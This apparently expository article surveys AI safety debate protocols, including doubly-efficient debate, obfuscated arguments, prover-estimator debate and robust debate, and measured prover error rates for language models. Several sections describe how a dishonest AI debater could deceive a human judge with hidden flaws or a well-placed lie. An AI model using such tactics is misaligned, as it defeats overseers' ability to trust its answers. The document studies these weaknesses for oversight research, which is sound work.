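1/3 + 1/150 + 1/25 + 1/50 = 2/5.

The first term is the chance that M would have output yes anyway. Small distortions add at most 1/150, large lies that survive add at most 1/25, and mistaken challenges by Bob add at most 1/50 over the whole debate. With a gap of 1/5 between completeness and soundness, the earlier formula for repetition requires 691 debates to reduce the risk of a wrong verdict to one in a million.

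### Twenty million answers

When Bob stops the debate, the judge collects 192d² ln 100 human answers. K is about 1 even for a computation that only asks one question and repeats the answer. At K = 1, d is 150, so the judge needs about 19.9 million answers to the same question, which would take about 166 years of full-time work at one minute each.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that their protocol needs only a constant amount of human judgement, and it is true that the amount does not grow with the length of the computation. But a judge who carried out the computation directly would ask at most T questions, so at K = 1 the protocol saves human effort only if the computation requires more than about 20 million questions. An asymptotic theorem describes how the required resources grow, and it can hold even when they are far too large for any computation that people would run.

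The number is larger than it needs to be. With Hoeffding's inequality, the judge would need only a sixth of the answers for the same accuracy. Setting d to 20K instead of 150K would still leave a usable gap between completeness (at least 0.59) and soundness error (at most 0.44). Together, these changes would reduce the number for K = 1 to about 59,000. This is a calculation from the published proof, not a published result.

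Geoffrey Irving also wrote a version of the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Its constants differ from the paper's, and the paper advises readers to trust the Lean constants if in doubt. Its random numbers come from outside the debate instead of from the debaters. According to Reservoir's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the Lean version counts oracle queries and proves that the protocol reaches the right verdict, but does not cover memory use. The formal statement gives both completeness and soundness as 3/5. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, explains that both are probabilities of success, so a soundness of 3/5 in the Lean version means the same as an error of 2/5 in the paper.

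### Errors inside and outside the tolerance

The tolerance lets an honest Alice misjudge every probability, as long as each error is small. With the published constants and K = 1, she must predict the share of people who would say yes to within 0.08 percentage points, and the judge allows a difference of 0.17 percentage points. A language model that was off by one percentage point would lose almost every challenge. With d = 20K, these limits rise to 0.6 and 1.25 percentage points.

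Alice can lose the debate through a single large error, even if her claim is true and all the other probabilities she states are perfect. An opponent who spots the error can stop the debate there and win. If Alice has a 0.1% chance of badly misjudging each of 1,000 steps, she makes at least one such error in 63% of debates.

Bob's large errors damage soundness. Suppose M outputs yes a third of the time, so Alice's claim is false. She can play honestly until the result is about to be no, then lie about the last decisive step. If Bob overlooks that lie with probability m, she wins with probability about 1/3 + 2m/3. Once m exceeds 1/4, she wins more than half of all debates, and repeating the debate makes the false verdict more likely. The judge cannot correct this, because judges check a number only when Bob asks.

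Bob can also lose by challenging too readily. If he stops the debate at a step where Alice's number is accurate, the judge rules for her, even though her overall claim is false. The proof therefore limits the risk of this to 1/(50T) at each step, or one in 50 million for a computation of a million steps. If the risk were one in a million, he would wrongly stop about 63% of debates that would otherwise run to the end.

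Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the debaters could rely on an approximate model of human judgement. Their proof covers a model that is off by much less than 1/(8d) on every question, but not one that is exact on almost all questions and badly wrong on a few. The proof also assumes that an honest Bob can estimate every step himself, so it does not cover obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can feasibly locate the flaw.

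## Flaws that neither debater can find

A debater can know that an argument is wrong without being able to say where. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) describe tests in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They found rule changes that dealt with several dishonest tactics, such as making an ambiguous statement and deciding later what it had meant. For AI debaters, their remedy for this tactic is to save a copy of the debater when it makes the statement, so that the opponent can question a copy that doesn't know how the debate continued. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments with a fatal error that is very hard to locate.

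A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two secret primes. A fast test can show that such a number is composite without finding a factor, but no one knows an efficient way to find the factors on an ordinary computer. Suppose Alice falsely claims that the number is prime. She argues that it has no factor in the lower half of the range of candidates and none in the upper half. Bob has run the fast test, so he knows that at least one of these subclaims is false. But neither he nor Alice knows which one, and to find out, they would have to start factoring the number.

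The smaller factor lies below the number's square root, and narrowing that range to a single number takes about 1,024 halvings. If Bob guesses which half to challenge each time, he finds the factor about once in 10³⁰⁸ debates. In the earlier debate about counting primes, Bob always knew the right half because in the theory he had unlimited computing power.

Barnes and Christiano doubt that this trick would fool a judge, because the judge could learn that factoring is much harder than checking a proof that the fast test works. The physics arguments offered no similar clue. A dishonest debater can build such an argument by choosing a related subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts the subclaim, uses it to support the answer, and repeats. After ten rounds, a wrong answer rests on about five false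 subclaims, and the debater doesn't know which ones are false.

Honest arguments were also long and fragile. Two of them had about 30 steps each when less than half written. On the final steps, the debaters' probabilities differed by at most a few percentage points, such as 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a step.

### The same evidence for a slip and a lie

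In all these debates, the judge sees a long argument, one debater who vouches for it, and another who says it must contain an error somewhere. Nearly every step the judge checks is correct, whether Alice planted the flaw, she made an honest mistake that she can't find, or the argument is perfect and Bob is lying about the flaw.

The judge therefore needs one rule for all three cases. Accepting such arguments makes the protocol unsound, and rejecting them makes it incomplete, because some true claims have only long, fragile arguments. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would probably find a flaw if the conclusion were false. The argument must therefore be short, or robust enough that its conclusion would be false only if it had many flaws.

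UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate needs to provide a reliable training signal.

### One oracle for people and another for machines

The doubly-efficient protocol avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. This may be impractical if a model reaches its answers through intuition learned from vast amounts of data. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving use one oracle to represent human judgment and another to represent the model's intuition, which can settle more questions but sometimes returns "don't know". People could check any answer from the second oracle by following a longer argument in steps they understand.

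Suppose Alice's reasoning takes 1,000 steps when she can rely on her intuition, and justifying each intuitive answer takes 1,000 steps that a human can judge. The full argument then has a million steps. In a recursive debate, Alice writes only the short version, Bob points to one doubtful answer, and she writes out the 1,000 steps behind it, for a total of 2,000 steps. This argument has two levels, the short version and the steps behind each answer. With k levels, the debate takes about 1,000k steps instead of 1,000ᵏ.

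The saving disappears if Bob doesn't know which answer to doubt. The second oracle might return "don't know" for every question in Alice's short version, but she can still answer each one yes or no. If one of her answers is wrong, Bob has to check all 1,000 answers, which again takes a million steps. A model with only a human oracle can't represent this situation, because both debaters can look up every answer.

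One possible remedy is to test whether Alice knows what she claims to know. Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in some interval. If the copy wrongly says no, Bob can reveal the factor. As with the hidden tests in quantum protocols, this works only if the copy can't tell Bob's questions from real ones.

Bob also needs to create questions whose answers he knows, and this isn't always possible. A cryptographic hash function, for example, scrambles its input in a way that is hard to reverse, so even Bob would find it hard to find an input that produces one fixed output. If the output can vary, he can choose the input first and calculate the output from it. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open which problems allow such tests.

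### Making Alice find the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) removes the requirement that Bob find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits the claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong.

At the start of the debate, Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw then comes up yes with the probability Bob stated, and Alice receives a small reward if the draw matches her answer.

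In each round, Alice says whether Bob's latest estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims, and a fixed rule derives the conclusion from their answers. Bob assigns a probability to every combination of answers. The protocol draws one combination at random from these probabilities, applies the rule to it, and compares the conclusion with Bob's earlier estimate. On average, Alice gains the difference if she named the right direction and loses it if she named the wrong one. She then picks a subclaim to continue with, and Bob's probability for it becomes the estimate for the next round.

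After d splits, the protocol compares Bob's last estimate with human judgment. A copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the underlying evidence for this comparison, so Alice can't tailor it to the dispute. The game is zero-sum, and the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, from 1/ρ^(d+1) for the initial reward to 1 at the end.

The number ρ measures how fragile the argument is. A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρe when the probability of each subclaim is off by at most e. This must hold for every e and every way of combining the errors. The smallest ρ that works equals the fractional block sensitivity of the rule at the true answers.

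For example, suppose a claim is true if at least five of nine studies support it, and six do. Bob can reverse the conclusion by saying that two of the six, chosen at random, are unsupportive. He then gives each of the six a one-in-three chance of being unsupportive, and the conclusion is certainly wrong, so ρ is 3. It is 5 if only five studies support the claim, and 1.8 if all nine do.

A debate with one split and ρ = 3 shows why the stakes have to grow by a factor of ρ. The stakes are 1/9, 1/3 and 1. The claim is true, but Bob gives it a probability of only 40%. Alice's initial reward averages 0.4/9, or 0.044, and she says that his estimate is too low. If Bob then tells the truth about the studies, the conclusion comes out true, and she gains (1 − 0.4)/3 = 0.2. If he instead keeps to his 40%, his conclusion is off by 0.6, so he must be off by at least 0.2 on some study. She picks that study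 and gains at least 0.2 in the final comparison. Either way, she earns at least 0.244, compared with 0.111 against an honest Bob.

### Why Bob can afford not to know

Now suppose Alice's claim is false. She says it follows from ten subclaims, which must all be true for the claim to hold, and neither debater knows which one is false. Bob can state that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be false. By his probabilities, each subclaim is 90% likely to be true, but Alice's claim is certainly false.

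Alice has to pick a subclaim and say in which direction 90% is wrong. If she says it is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. She could gain on average only if she knew something about where the flaw is, and then the flaw would no longer be hidden from her.

The general proof shows that for any fixed Alice, some Bob can state probabilities that she can't tell from the truth. This means no test built from a few calls to Alice's own strategy gives noticeably different average results on the true answers and on random draws from Bob's probabilities. The proof starts with a Bob who considers all 2^q combinations of answers to the q subclaims equally likely. Whenever a test's average results differ by δ or more, the proof adjusts his probabilities towards the truth. At most about 9 · 2^q/δ² adjustments are possible, or about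 92 million for ten subclaims and δ = 1%.

Nobody can carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires knowing the true answers. The proof shows only that such a Bob exists, and training would have to find him. The proof also assumes that Bob can use the same heuristics as Alice. In the discussion of *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Irving says that the guarantee doesn't hold if Alice is a stronger or very different model. She might then know where a flaw is while Bob doesn't.

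### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

The completeness part of the main theorem assumes that Alice has an available strategy with which she answers the question and every subclaim correctly on all but a fraction γ of questions. Her arguments must also be ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ of questions. Then, on at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of questions, an honest Alice has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.

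For soundness, the theorem says that every strategy of Alice's has an opponent who holds her average payoff to at most

P(Alice's answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

If Alice answers a tenth of all questions wrongly, she therefore loses about a tenth of the honest payoff, provided that η is much smaller than that. For questions of length n, Bob needs a circuit of size on the order of q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², in which each gate may call Alice's strategy.

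With five splits and ρ = 3, the honest payoff is 1/729. Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that training needs on the order of ρᵈ debates, here 243, before it gives a useful signal. If each split has nine subclaims and Bob picks one at random each time, as in naive recursive debate, the number is 9⁵, or 59,049.

The amount of computation Bob needs reduces this advantage. The allowance η must be smaller than the honest payoff, so 1/η² grows at least as fast as ρ^(2d), while the full argument grows as qᵈ. The published bound therefore saves work on deep arguments only if ρ is below √q. With six supportive studies out of nine, ρ = 3 = √q, so the bound saves nothing. Repeatedly halving a computation, as in the bisection game, is worse, because both halves must be correct and ρ = q = 2.

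The factor 2^(3q) is 134 million for nine subclaims and about 10⁸⁹ for a split into 99 papers. These figures follow from the bound but are not in the paper. A trained Bob might need much less computing power than the bound allows.

### A corrected definition of stability

The main theorem in the first version of the paper, from June 2025, contained an error in the definition of stability. A corrected version appeared in July 2026 with three new co-authors.

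In the first version, Bob stated the probability of each subclaim given the answers to the previous ones. Stability limited the effect of small errors in these probabilities. The main construction required errors to halve between the subclaims and the conclusion. As Brown-Cohen and Irving described it, if Bob gave every subclaim a probability of 90%, he should give the conclusion about 95%.

The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim and allows Bob's errors to occur together. For example, he can say there is a 10% chance that all the subclaims are false at once. The probability of each subclaim is then off by 10 percentage points, and that of the conclusion can be off by just as much. So ρ can't be below 1 unless the conclusion doesn't depend on the subclaims. Errors no longer shrink from level to level, and the honest payoff usually falls exponentially with the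 number of splits.

The correction also affects a proposed way of making arguments more stable. The first version proved that majority votes could make an argument stable if every step had enough independent evidence. John von Neumann had used the same method to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The protocol doesn't check whether the evidence is independent, so the debaters would need another way to establish that.

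Under the corrected definition, this method can make an argument less stable. Suppose a conclusion requires all ten of its steps to be right, so ρ is 10. If each step becomes a majority vote over three pieces of evidence, Bob can pick one step at random and call two of its three pieces false. Under his probabilities, each piece is false with probability 1/15 and the conclusion is certainly false, so ρ rises to 15. Independent evidence doesn't prevent this, because the correlation is in the probabilities Bob states. This calculation follows from the definition but isn't in the paper.

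Voting still helps when the conclusion itself depends on a vote, as in the example with nine studies.

### Which honest errors the theorem allows

The theorem allows Bob to be ignorant about every subclaim, as long as Alice can't exploit his ignorance. It allows Alice to fail completely on a fraction γ of questions, but on the other questions she has to answer every subclaim correctly.

With nine subclaims per split and five splits, an argument contains 66,429 subclaims. If Alice had an independent one-in-100,000 chance of error on each, she would make at least one mistake in about half of all arguments. The theorem would give her no guarantee on those questions, even if the mistake had no effect on the conclusion.

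A dishonest Bob could exploit such a mistake. Suppose Alice wrongly believes that a certain study doesn't support the claim, and Bob gives it a probability of 50%. If she takes the debate to that study and says his estimate is too high, the human judge finds that the study does support the claim, and she loses 0.5. With ρ = 3 and five splits, that loss is more than 360 times the honest payoff of 1/729. The growing stakes let Alice recover from Bob's earlier lies, but they also greatly increase what she loses from her own late mistakes.

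The theorem's corollary about training concerns a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob chooses the best response to it. If Alice chooses her best strategy under these conditions, she answers more than 95% of questions correctly. But with the same ρ and number of splits, the corollary applies only if some strategy available to her fails to know the answers on at most one question in 72,900. Unstable arguments must be just as rare. The corollary therefore assumes that Alice could be far more reliable than it guarantees she will be after training.

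Completeness requires stability and a knowledgeable Alice, but soundness requires neither. If a true claim has only fragile arguments, Alice may earn too little for defending it, but she doesn't gain by lying instead. This is why Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that stability matters for usefulness but not safety. They add that developers could detect the problem from a low average payoff. But a high payoff is reassuring only if Bob plays well, because a weak Bob could let a lying Alice earn too much.

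In a comment on the first version, Barnes praised the technical work but argued that it didn't solve the original examples. A judge could always preserve soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was recognising which of those arguments were honest, and the protocol still fails to reward many of the honest ones. For example, a model that learns to translate without examples of translations may be able to identify a correct translation without having a short, stable argument to prove it correct.

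Soundness also holds only on average over questions. More than 95% of answers are guaranteed to be correct, but the remaining errors could fall on the questions that matter most, if those are rare in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues thought an average-case analysis was probably necessary, but Li and colleagues have since found a protocol for the same stable problems with a guarantee that holds for every question.

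## Debates that reject arguments resting on a single step

Li and colleagues get their stronger guarantee by rejecting fragile arguments. If a few well-hidden errors among Alice's subclaims could reverse her conclusion, she loses the debate at once, even if the conclusion is true. If the argument is robust, a false conclusion must rest on many false subclaims, so Bob has a fair chance of finding one by picking a subclaim at random, even if he doesn't know where the flaw is.

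### How well errors can hide

The protocol measures fragility by fractional block sensitivity, the number ρ from prover-estimator debate. In prover-estimator debate, ρ depends on the true answers to the subclaims. Li and colleagues instead calculate it from Alice's answers, so Bob can check it without knowing which answers are right.

Let f be the rule that derives the conclusion from the answers, and let z be Alice's answers. A set B of subclaims is a sensitive block if reversing her answers to all of B, and to nothing else, reverses the conclusion. Give each sensitive block a weight w(B) of at least 0, so that the blocks containing any one subclaim weigh at most 1 in total. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that fits:

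fbs(f, z) = max Σ w(B), where the blocks containing subclaim i satisfy Σ w(B) ≤ 1, for every i.

This is a linear program, and every linear program that has an optimum also has a dual, a mirror-image problem with the same optimal value. Here the dual puts a weight tᵢ of at least 0 on each subclaim and makes the total as small as possible:

fbs(f, z) = min Σ tᵢ, where the subclaims in B satisfy Σ tᵢ ≥ 1, for every sensitive block B.

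The maximum describes a liar who spreads the risk of error across subclaims so thinly that none looks suspicious, and the minimum describes a checker who tries to cover every set of fatal errors with as little effort as possible.

Suppose a conclusion needs all n of its subclaims to be true (an AND), and Alice says they all are. Each subclaim is a sensitive block by itself. Giving each of these n blocks a weight of 1 shows that the maximum is at least n, and setting every tᵢ to 1 shows that the minimum is at most n, so the fractional block sensitivity is exactly n.

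In the earlier example, a claim is true if most of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. Every sensitive block then contains at least 17 of those 66. Setting tᵢ to 1/17 for the 66 papers and to 0 for the others satisfies the dual, with a total of 66/17, or about 3.9. Spreading a total weight of 66/17 equally over all sets of 17 supporting papers satisfies the original program. Both solutions are optimal because their totals are equal.

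Fractional block sensitivity comes from query complexity, the study of how many input values an algorithm must read. Kulkarni and Tal (2013), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, describe it as a relaxation of ordinary block sensitivity, which counts sensitive blocks that don't overlap. Only three such blocks of 17 fit into 66 papers, so the ordinary measure is 3. A checker who wants to be certain of the majority has to read 50 supporting papers. One who accepts some risk can read far fewer, and fractional block sensitivity gives the number needed, up to a constant factor. If the majority is false, three random picks from Alice's 66 include a false one at least 59% of the time.

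The protocol allows an argument to rest on one decisive step if everyone can see which step it is. It rejects arguments in which an error in any one of many steps could overturn the conclusion. Suppose the claim also requires a particular data set to be genuine. That subclaim forms its own sensitive block with a weight of 1, so the total rises only from 3.9 to 4.9, and Bob checks the data set about a fifth of the time. The ε-robust circuits of Chen and colleagues give every answer the same weight, so one decisive answer in 100 would count as a sensitivity of 100.

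Sensitivity also depends on which side Alice takes. If she says that an AND is false because one subclaim is false, only reversing the answer on that subclaim can reverse the conclusion, so ρ is 1. She can refute a 1,000-step proof by naming a bad step, but she can't defend such a proof if the protocol allows only small values of ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use debate for conclusions that draw on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

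### The protocol

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the rule, a limit ρ, and a number of levels d. Alice answers the question, then splits her claim into q subclaims and answers each of them. If applying the rule to these answers doesn't give the answer she is defending, she loses.

Bob then solves the dual program. If the total weight exceeds ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise he picks subclaim i with probability tᵢ divided by the total weight, and Alice has to defend her answer to it in the same way. After d levels, a human judges the remaining subclaim directly, and Alice wins if her answer matches the human's.

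An honest Alice wins every time if she can find splits that stay within the limit and can answer every subclaim correctly. With 99 subclaims per split and three levels, she answers 297 subclaims in a debate, although the full argument has 970,299 subclaims at its bottom level. Bob's calculation could be harder, because the dual may have a constraint for nearly every set of subclaims, and 99 subclaims form about 6 × 10²⁹ sets. For a majority vote, though, the solution is the simple formula above.

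### Why a false claim loses often enough

Suppose Alice's current claim is false and her split passes both checks. Let B be the set of subclaims she has answered wrongly. Reversing only those answers would make all her answers correct. The rule would then give the true conclusion, which is the opposite of hers, so B is a sensitive block.

The dual gives every sensitive block a weight of at least 1, and the sensitivity check has limited the total weight to ρ. Bob therefore picks a subclaim in B with probability at least 1/ρ. If he does, Alice is again defending a false claim, one level further down. Repeating the argument over d levels gives

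P(Alice loses) ≥ 1/ρᵈ.

If Alice fails a check along the way, she loses immediately. The proof holds regardless of how she chooses her lies or how much computing power she has.

With three levels and a limit of ρ = 4, which the vote of 66 to 33 just satisfies, a liar loses each debate with probability at least 1/64. This is a weak result for a single debate, but an honest Alice never loses, so one loss proves the claim false. After 878 debates, a liar's chance of having won them all is below one in a million, and the judge has answered at most 878 questions.

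Li and colleagues stress that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's.

The depth limit matters as much as the limit on ρ. Alice's false argument that RSA-2048 is prime has a sensitivity of only 2 at each split, so it would pass every check. But because the argument has 1,024 levels, Bob would have almost no chance of catching her.

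### Why no protocol can do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that the ρᵈ scaling is unavoidable if Bob and the judge can learn about human judgment only by asking questions. The proof treats Bob and the judge as a single checker that sees Alice's whole argument, talks to her freely and asks the human oracle m questions.

For a true claim, the weights w(B) let us draw a sensitive block at random so that each subclaim of the top split belongs to it with probability at most 1/ρ. Some block therefore receives at most 1/ρ of the questions the checker asks about the subclaims at the bottom. An adversary reverses the truth of every subclaim in that block by reversing, within each one, a block that receives a similarly small share of the questions, and so on down to the bottom.

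After d levels, the adversary has reversed the top claim by changing answers that receive at most 1/ρᵈ of the questions. The checker comes across a changed answer with probability at most m/ρᵈ. Otherwise it sees exactly what it would have seen if the claim were true. To be wrong with probability at most ε in both cases, it needs

m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ.

For ρ = 4, three levels and a 1% risk of error, the minimum is 63 questions, while the protocol uses up to 293 debates. The bound assumes that the questions at the bottom are all different, because if every subclaim of an AND led to the same question, one answer would settle them all.

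The exponential growth with depth comes from how fractional sensitivity behaves when one rule is nested inside another. Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan (2013), in *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures*, show that the nested rule's fractional sensitivity is at most the product of the two rules' fractional sensitivities, and often equals it. Ordinary block sensitivity lacks this property. They discuss a six-input rule with block sensitivity 4 whose sensitivity grows by a factor of about 4.5 per level when it is nested inside itself many times. A protocol that counted separate blocks would therefore underestimate how hard errors can be to find in a deep argument.

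The number m includes Bob's own questions. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge needs to settle only one step, but the debaters must work through the whole argument, which takes on the order of qᵈ steps.

Li and colleagues see two possible ways to get past the bound. Bob might use his own ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol ignores. A protocol might also use more than the answers to questions, as sum-check does, but Li and colleagues doubt that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment.

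### An honest Alice who makes mistakes

The completeness theorem assumes that Alice answers every subclaim correctly. Li and colleagues do not analyse what happens when she errs, so the calculations below follow from their protocol but are not in their paper.

Suppose the claim is true, and at each level Bob's random pick lands on a wrong answer with probability at most δ. Then Alice loses a debate of d levels with probability at most dδ, which is 0.3% when δ = 0.1% and d = 3. But if a single loss is enough to reject her argument, her chance of passing all 878 debates may be only 7%.

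The judge can instead count losses against a threshold, as in ordinary repetition. A liar loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ in each debate, whatever happened in the earlier ones, so the judge can tell the two apart as long as

dδ < 1/ρᵈ.

In 2,000 debates with ρ = 4 and d = 3, an honest Alice loses at most 6 on average, and a liar loses at least 31. If the judge accepts Alice's claim when she loses no more than 15, the chance of rejecting an honest Alice is at most about one in 2,000, and the chance of accepting a liar is at most about one in 1,100.

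The tolerable error rate shrinks quickly with depth, because each extra level divides it by more than ρ. To leave any gap at all, Alice's error rate δ must be below these values:

| Levels | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 8 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 200 |
| 3 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 192 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 160 | 1 in 5,120 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,240 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 billion |

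If Alice errs on one answer in 1,000, she can therefore manage three levels at ρ = 4, but not five. If the evidence is stronger and all 99 papers support the claim, ρ falls to just under 2 and she can manage five levels.

These limits are slightly pessimistic, because Alice may win a debate even after mistakenly defending a false subclaim, if she makes consistent mistakes further down and Bob misses them.

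The expected 6 losses are also an average, which applies to each true claim only if Alice makes her mistakes independently in each debate. If she wrongly counts the same paper among her 66 at the top level every time, Bob picks it in about 30 of the 2,000 debates, so she could lose nearly as often as a liar. If each of the 66 answers has a 0.1% chance of containing such a lasting mistake, about 6% of true claims are affected. A lasting mistake in one split at the second level does far less harm, because Bob reaches it only about once in 4,400 debates, so Alice should take most care over the few answers at the top.

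### Who makes the random choice

In the published protocol, Bob picks the subclaim. This is safe if Alice never errs, because a hostile Bob then has no wrong answer to pick. But if she errs on 0.1% of answers, the 66³ bottom-level subclaims that he can reach include nearly 290 mistakes. If he can find one, he can steer every debate towards it.

Barnes and Christiano describe one of their physics debates, in which an honest argument had more than 20 steps and the honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had examined the ninth. The argument's author hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available to support that step. A uniformly random choice would have landed on it less than 5% of the time, but an opponent who noticed the weakness could choose it deliberately. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe rules that let the malicious debater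 choose which disputed point to pursue. They used these rules because they had not settled how to make that choice and wanted a conservative test.

For the debate to tolerate honest errors, the judge or a trusted source of randomness has to make the choice. Bob then has nothing left to decide, since anyone can apply the rule and calculate the weights. The debate becomes a spot check of a single prover, which protects an honest Alice but makes no use of what a helpful Bob knows. If Bob could see the flaw in a false argument, he could win nearly every debate by pointing to it, whereas the random choice may find it in only one debate in 64.

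### Mistakes that fail a check

Choosing a subclaim at random does not protect Alice if her mistake makes her fail a check before the choice. She can avoid most inconsistencies by applying the rule to her own answers before she sends them, but the sensitivity limit is harder to satisfy. Suppose 66 papers support the claim and she wrongly marks one as unsupportive. The remaining 65 give a sensitivity of 65/16, or about 4.06, so she loses immediately under a limit of 4.

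Raising the limit to 4.5 would let her miss three supporting papers. But a liar might then lose only one debate in 91 instead of one in 64, and the highest tolerable error rate at three levels would fall from one in 192 to one in 273.

If Alice is unsure about two or three papers, she can also use some of this slack to mark them as unsupportive and defend only the ones she is confident about. The dual gives no weight to papers she marks this way, so nobody will question those answers. Soundness is unaffected because the proof covers any answers she might give. The rules of Barnes, Christiano and colleagues similarly let a debater concede an objection instead of contesting it.

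### When the judge errs too

Errors by the judge make both honest debaters and liars lose more often. If the judge independently gets 1% of the final questions wrong, an honest Alice with the error rate above loses up to 1.3% of debates, and a liar loses at least 2.5%. The gap between them is almost as wide as before, but both counts vary more by chance, so keeping both risks below one in 1,000 takes about 5,000 debates instead of 2,000. Setting the threshold also requires knowing the judge's error rate.

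Repetition can average out these errors because every debate concerns the same claim. Wrong verdicts can do more damage when each question comes up only once and the debaters are still learning what the judge will accept. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who see only the verdicts, never the right answers. For any constant M above 1, it constructs a problem that debaters can learn with M mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the number of mistakes can grow in proportion to M times k. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees a label after each guess, k wrong labels cause only about k mistakes in the long run. Debaters can therefore have a much higher error rate than the judge, even when the judge is rarely wrong.

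## Language models as provers: what has been measured

All these tolerances depend on how often a real prover errs, and for a language model that rate has to be measured. In the cleanest tests, researchers give the model true claims and count how often a verifier with proven soundness accepts.

### Right answers with failed proofs

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) trains models to answer a question and then convince a fixed verifier that the answer is right. The verifier is an ordinary algorithm. Soundness has its usual meaning, with error s.

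Completeness needs a different measure, because the usual guarantee is only that some ideal prover always succeeds. Amit and colleagues define a model's verifiability as the probability that the verifier accepts its answer to a question drawn from a given distribution. A model with verifiability β answers at least a fraction β − s of those questions correctly, where s is the soundness error. The model's mistakes reduce β but leave s unchanged, so the verifier rejects more often but is no more likely to accept a wrong answer.

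The test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers up to 10,000. To prove that y is the greatest common divisor of a and b, the model supplies integers u and v with ua + vb = y. For 84 and 30, u = −1 and v = 3 prove the answer 6, because −84 + 90 = 6. The verifier checks that y divides both a and b and that ua + vb = y. If y divides both numbers, it can't exceed their greatest common divisor. The greatest common divisor also divides ua + vb, which equals y, so it can't exceed y. Any answer that passes both checks is therefore correct, so s is zero.

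Amit and colleagues trained a small language model, with 6.3 million parameters, in several ways and tested each version on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Right answer | Accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating accepted proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

During reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own proofs, and training reinforced the ones the verifier accepted. This took four million iterations, compared with 100,000 for imitation. It also requires a model whose proofs sometimes pass already, since otherwise there is nothing to reinforce. The intermediate steps came from Euclid's algorithm, the standard way to calculate u and v. Models trained on only the first few steps still learned to prove some answers that needed more.

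The model that only imitated accepted proofs gave wrong answers just 1.2% of the time, but the verifier rejected 39.7% of its answers, so about 97% of the rejected answers were right. With intermediate steps, the share of rejected answers that were right was still about 65%. A rejection from these verifiers usually meant a faulty proof of a correct answer.

Because s is zero here, the user can also let the model retry as often as necessary without risking accepting a wrong divisor. When s is positive, the risk over k attempts is at most ks. Retrying helps only if the failure doesn't recur, and Kim, Gu and colleagues found that capable language models fail systematically on some families of mathematics problems.

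Longer proofs are harder to learn. Under simplifying assumptions that neural networks generally don't satisfy, Amit and colleagues prove a bound on the number of training examples a prover needs to learn by imitation. The bound grows with the square of the number of tokens the prover must send, and with the inverse square of the permitted failure rate. Reducing failures from 4% to 1% would multiply the bound by 16.

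### Six interactive verifiers

Shu and colleagues tested general-purpose language models in 2026, using 100 cases from 15 families of problems. In 36 cases, the model sends a single certificate. For example, it might send the largest possible flow through a network, together with a bottleneck that rules out anything larger. Another 24 cases use existing verification tools: Lean for mathematics, Dafny for programs, and DRAT proofs that a logical formula has no solution. The remaining 40 use interactive protocols from six families:

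| Family | What the prover has to do | Completeness error | Soundness error, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph non-isomorphism | Name the source of each of 24 shuffled graphs | 0 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Sum-check | Find a sum over at least 2²⁸⁸ inputs and defend it | 0 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Layered circuits | Evaluate a circuit and defend the output layer by layer | 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Circuit image size | Find inputs that meet random conditions in at least 64 of 128 trials | below 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
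| Quantified formulas | Defend a formula's truth over as many as 990 rounds | 0 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Hamiltonian cycle | Send 24 relabelled graphs, then reveal either the relabelling or a cycle through all points of each | 0 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ |

An ideal prover almost never fails these tests, so practically every rejection comes from a failure of the model or the software around it.

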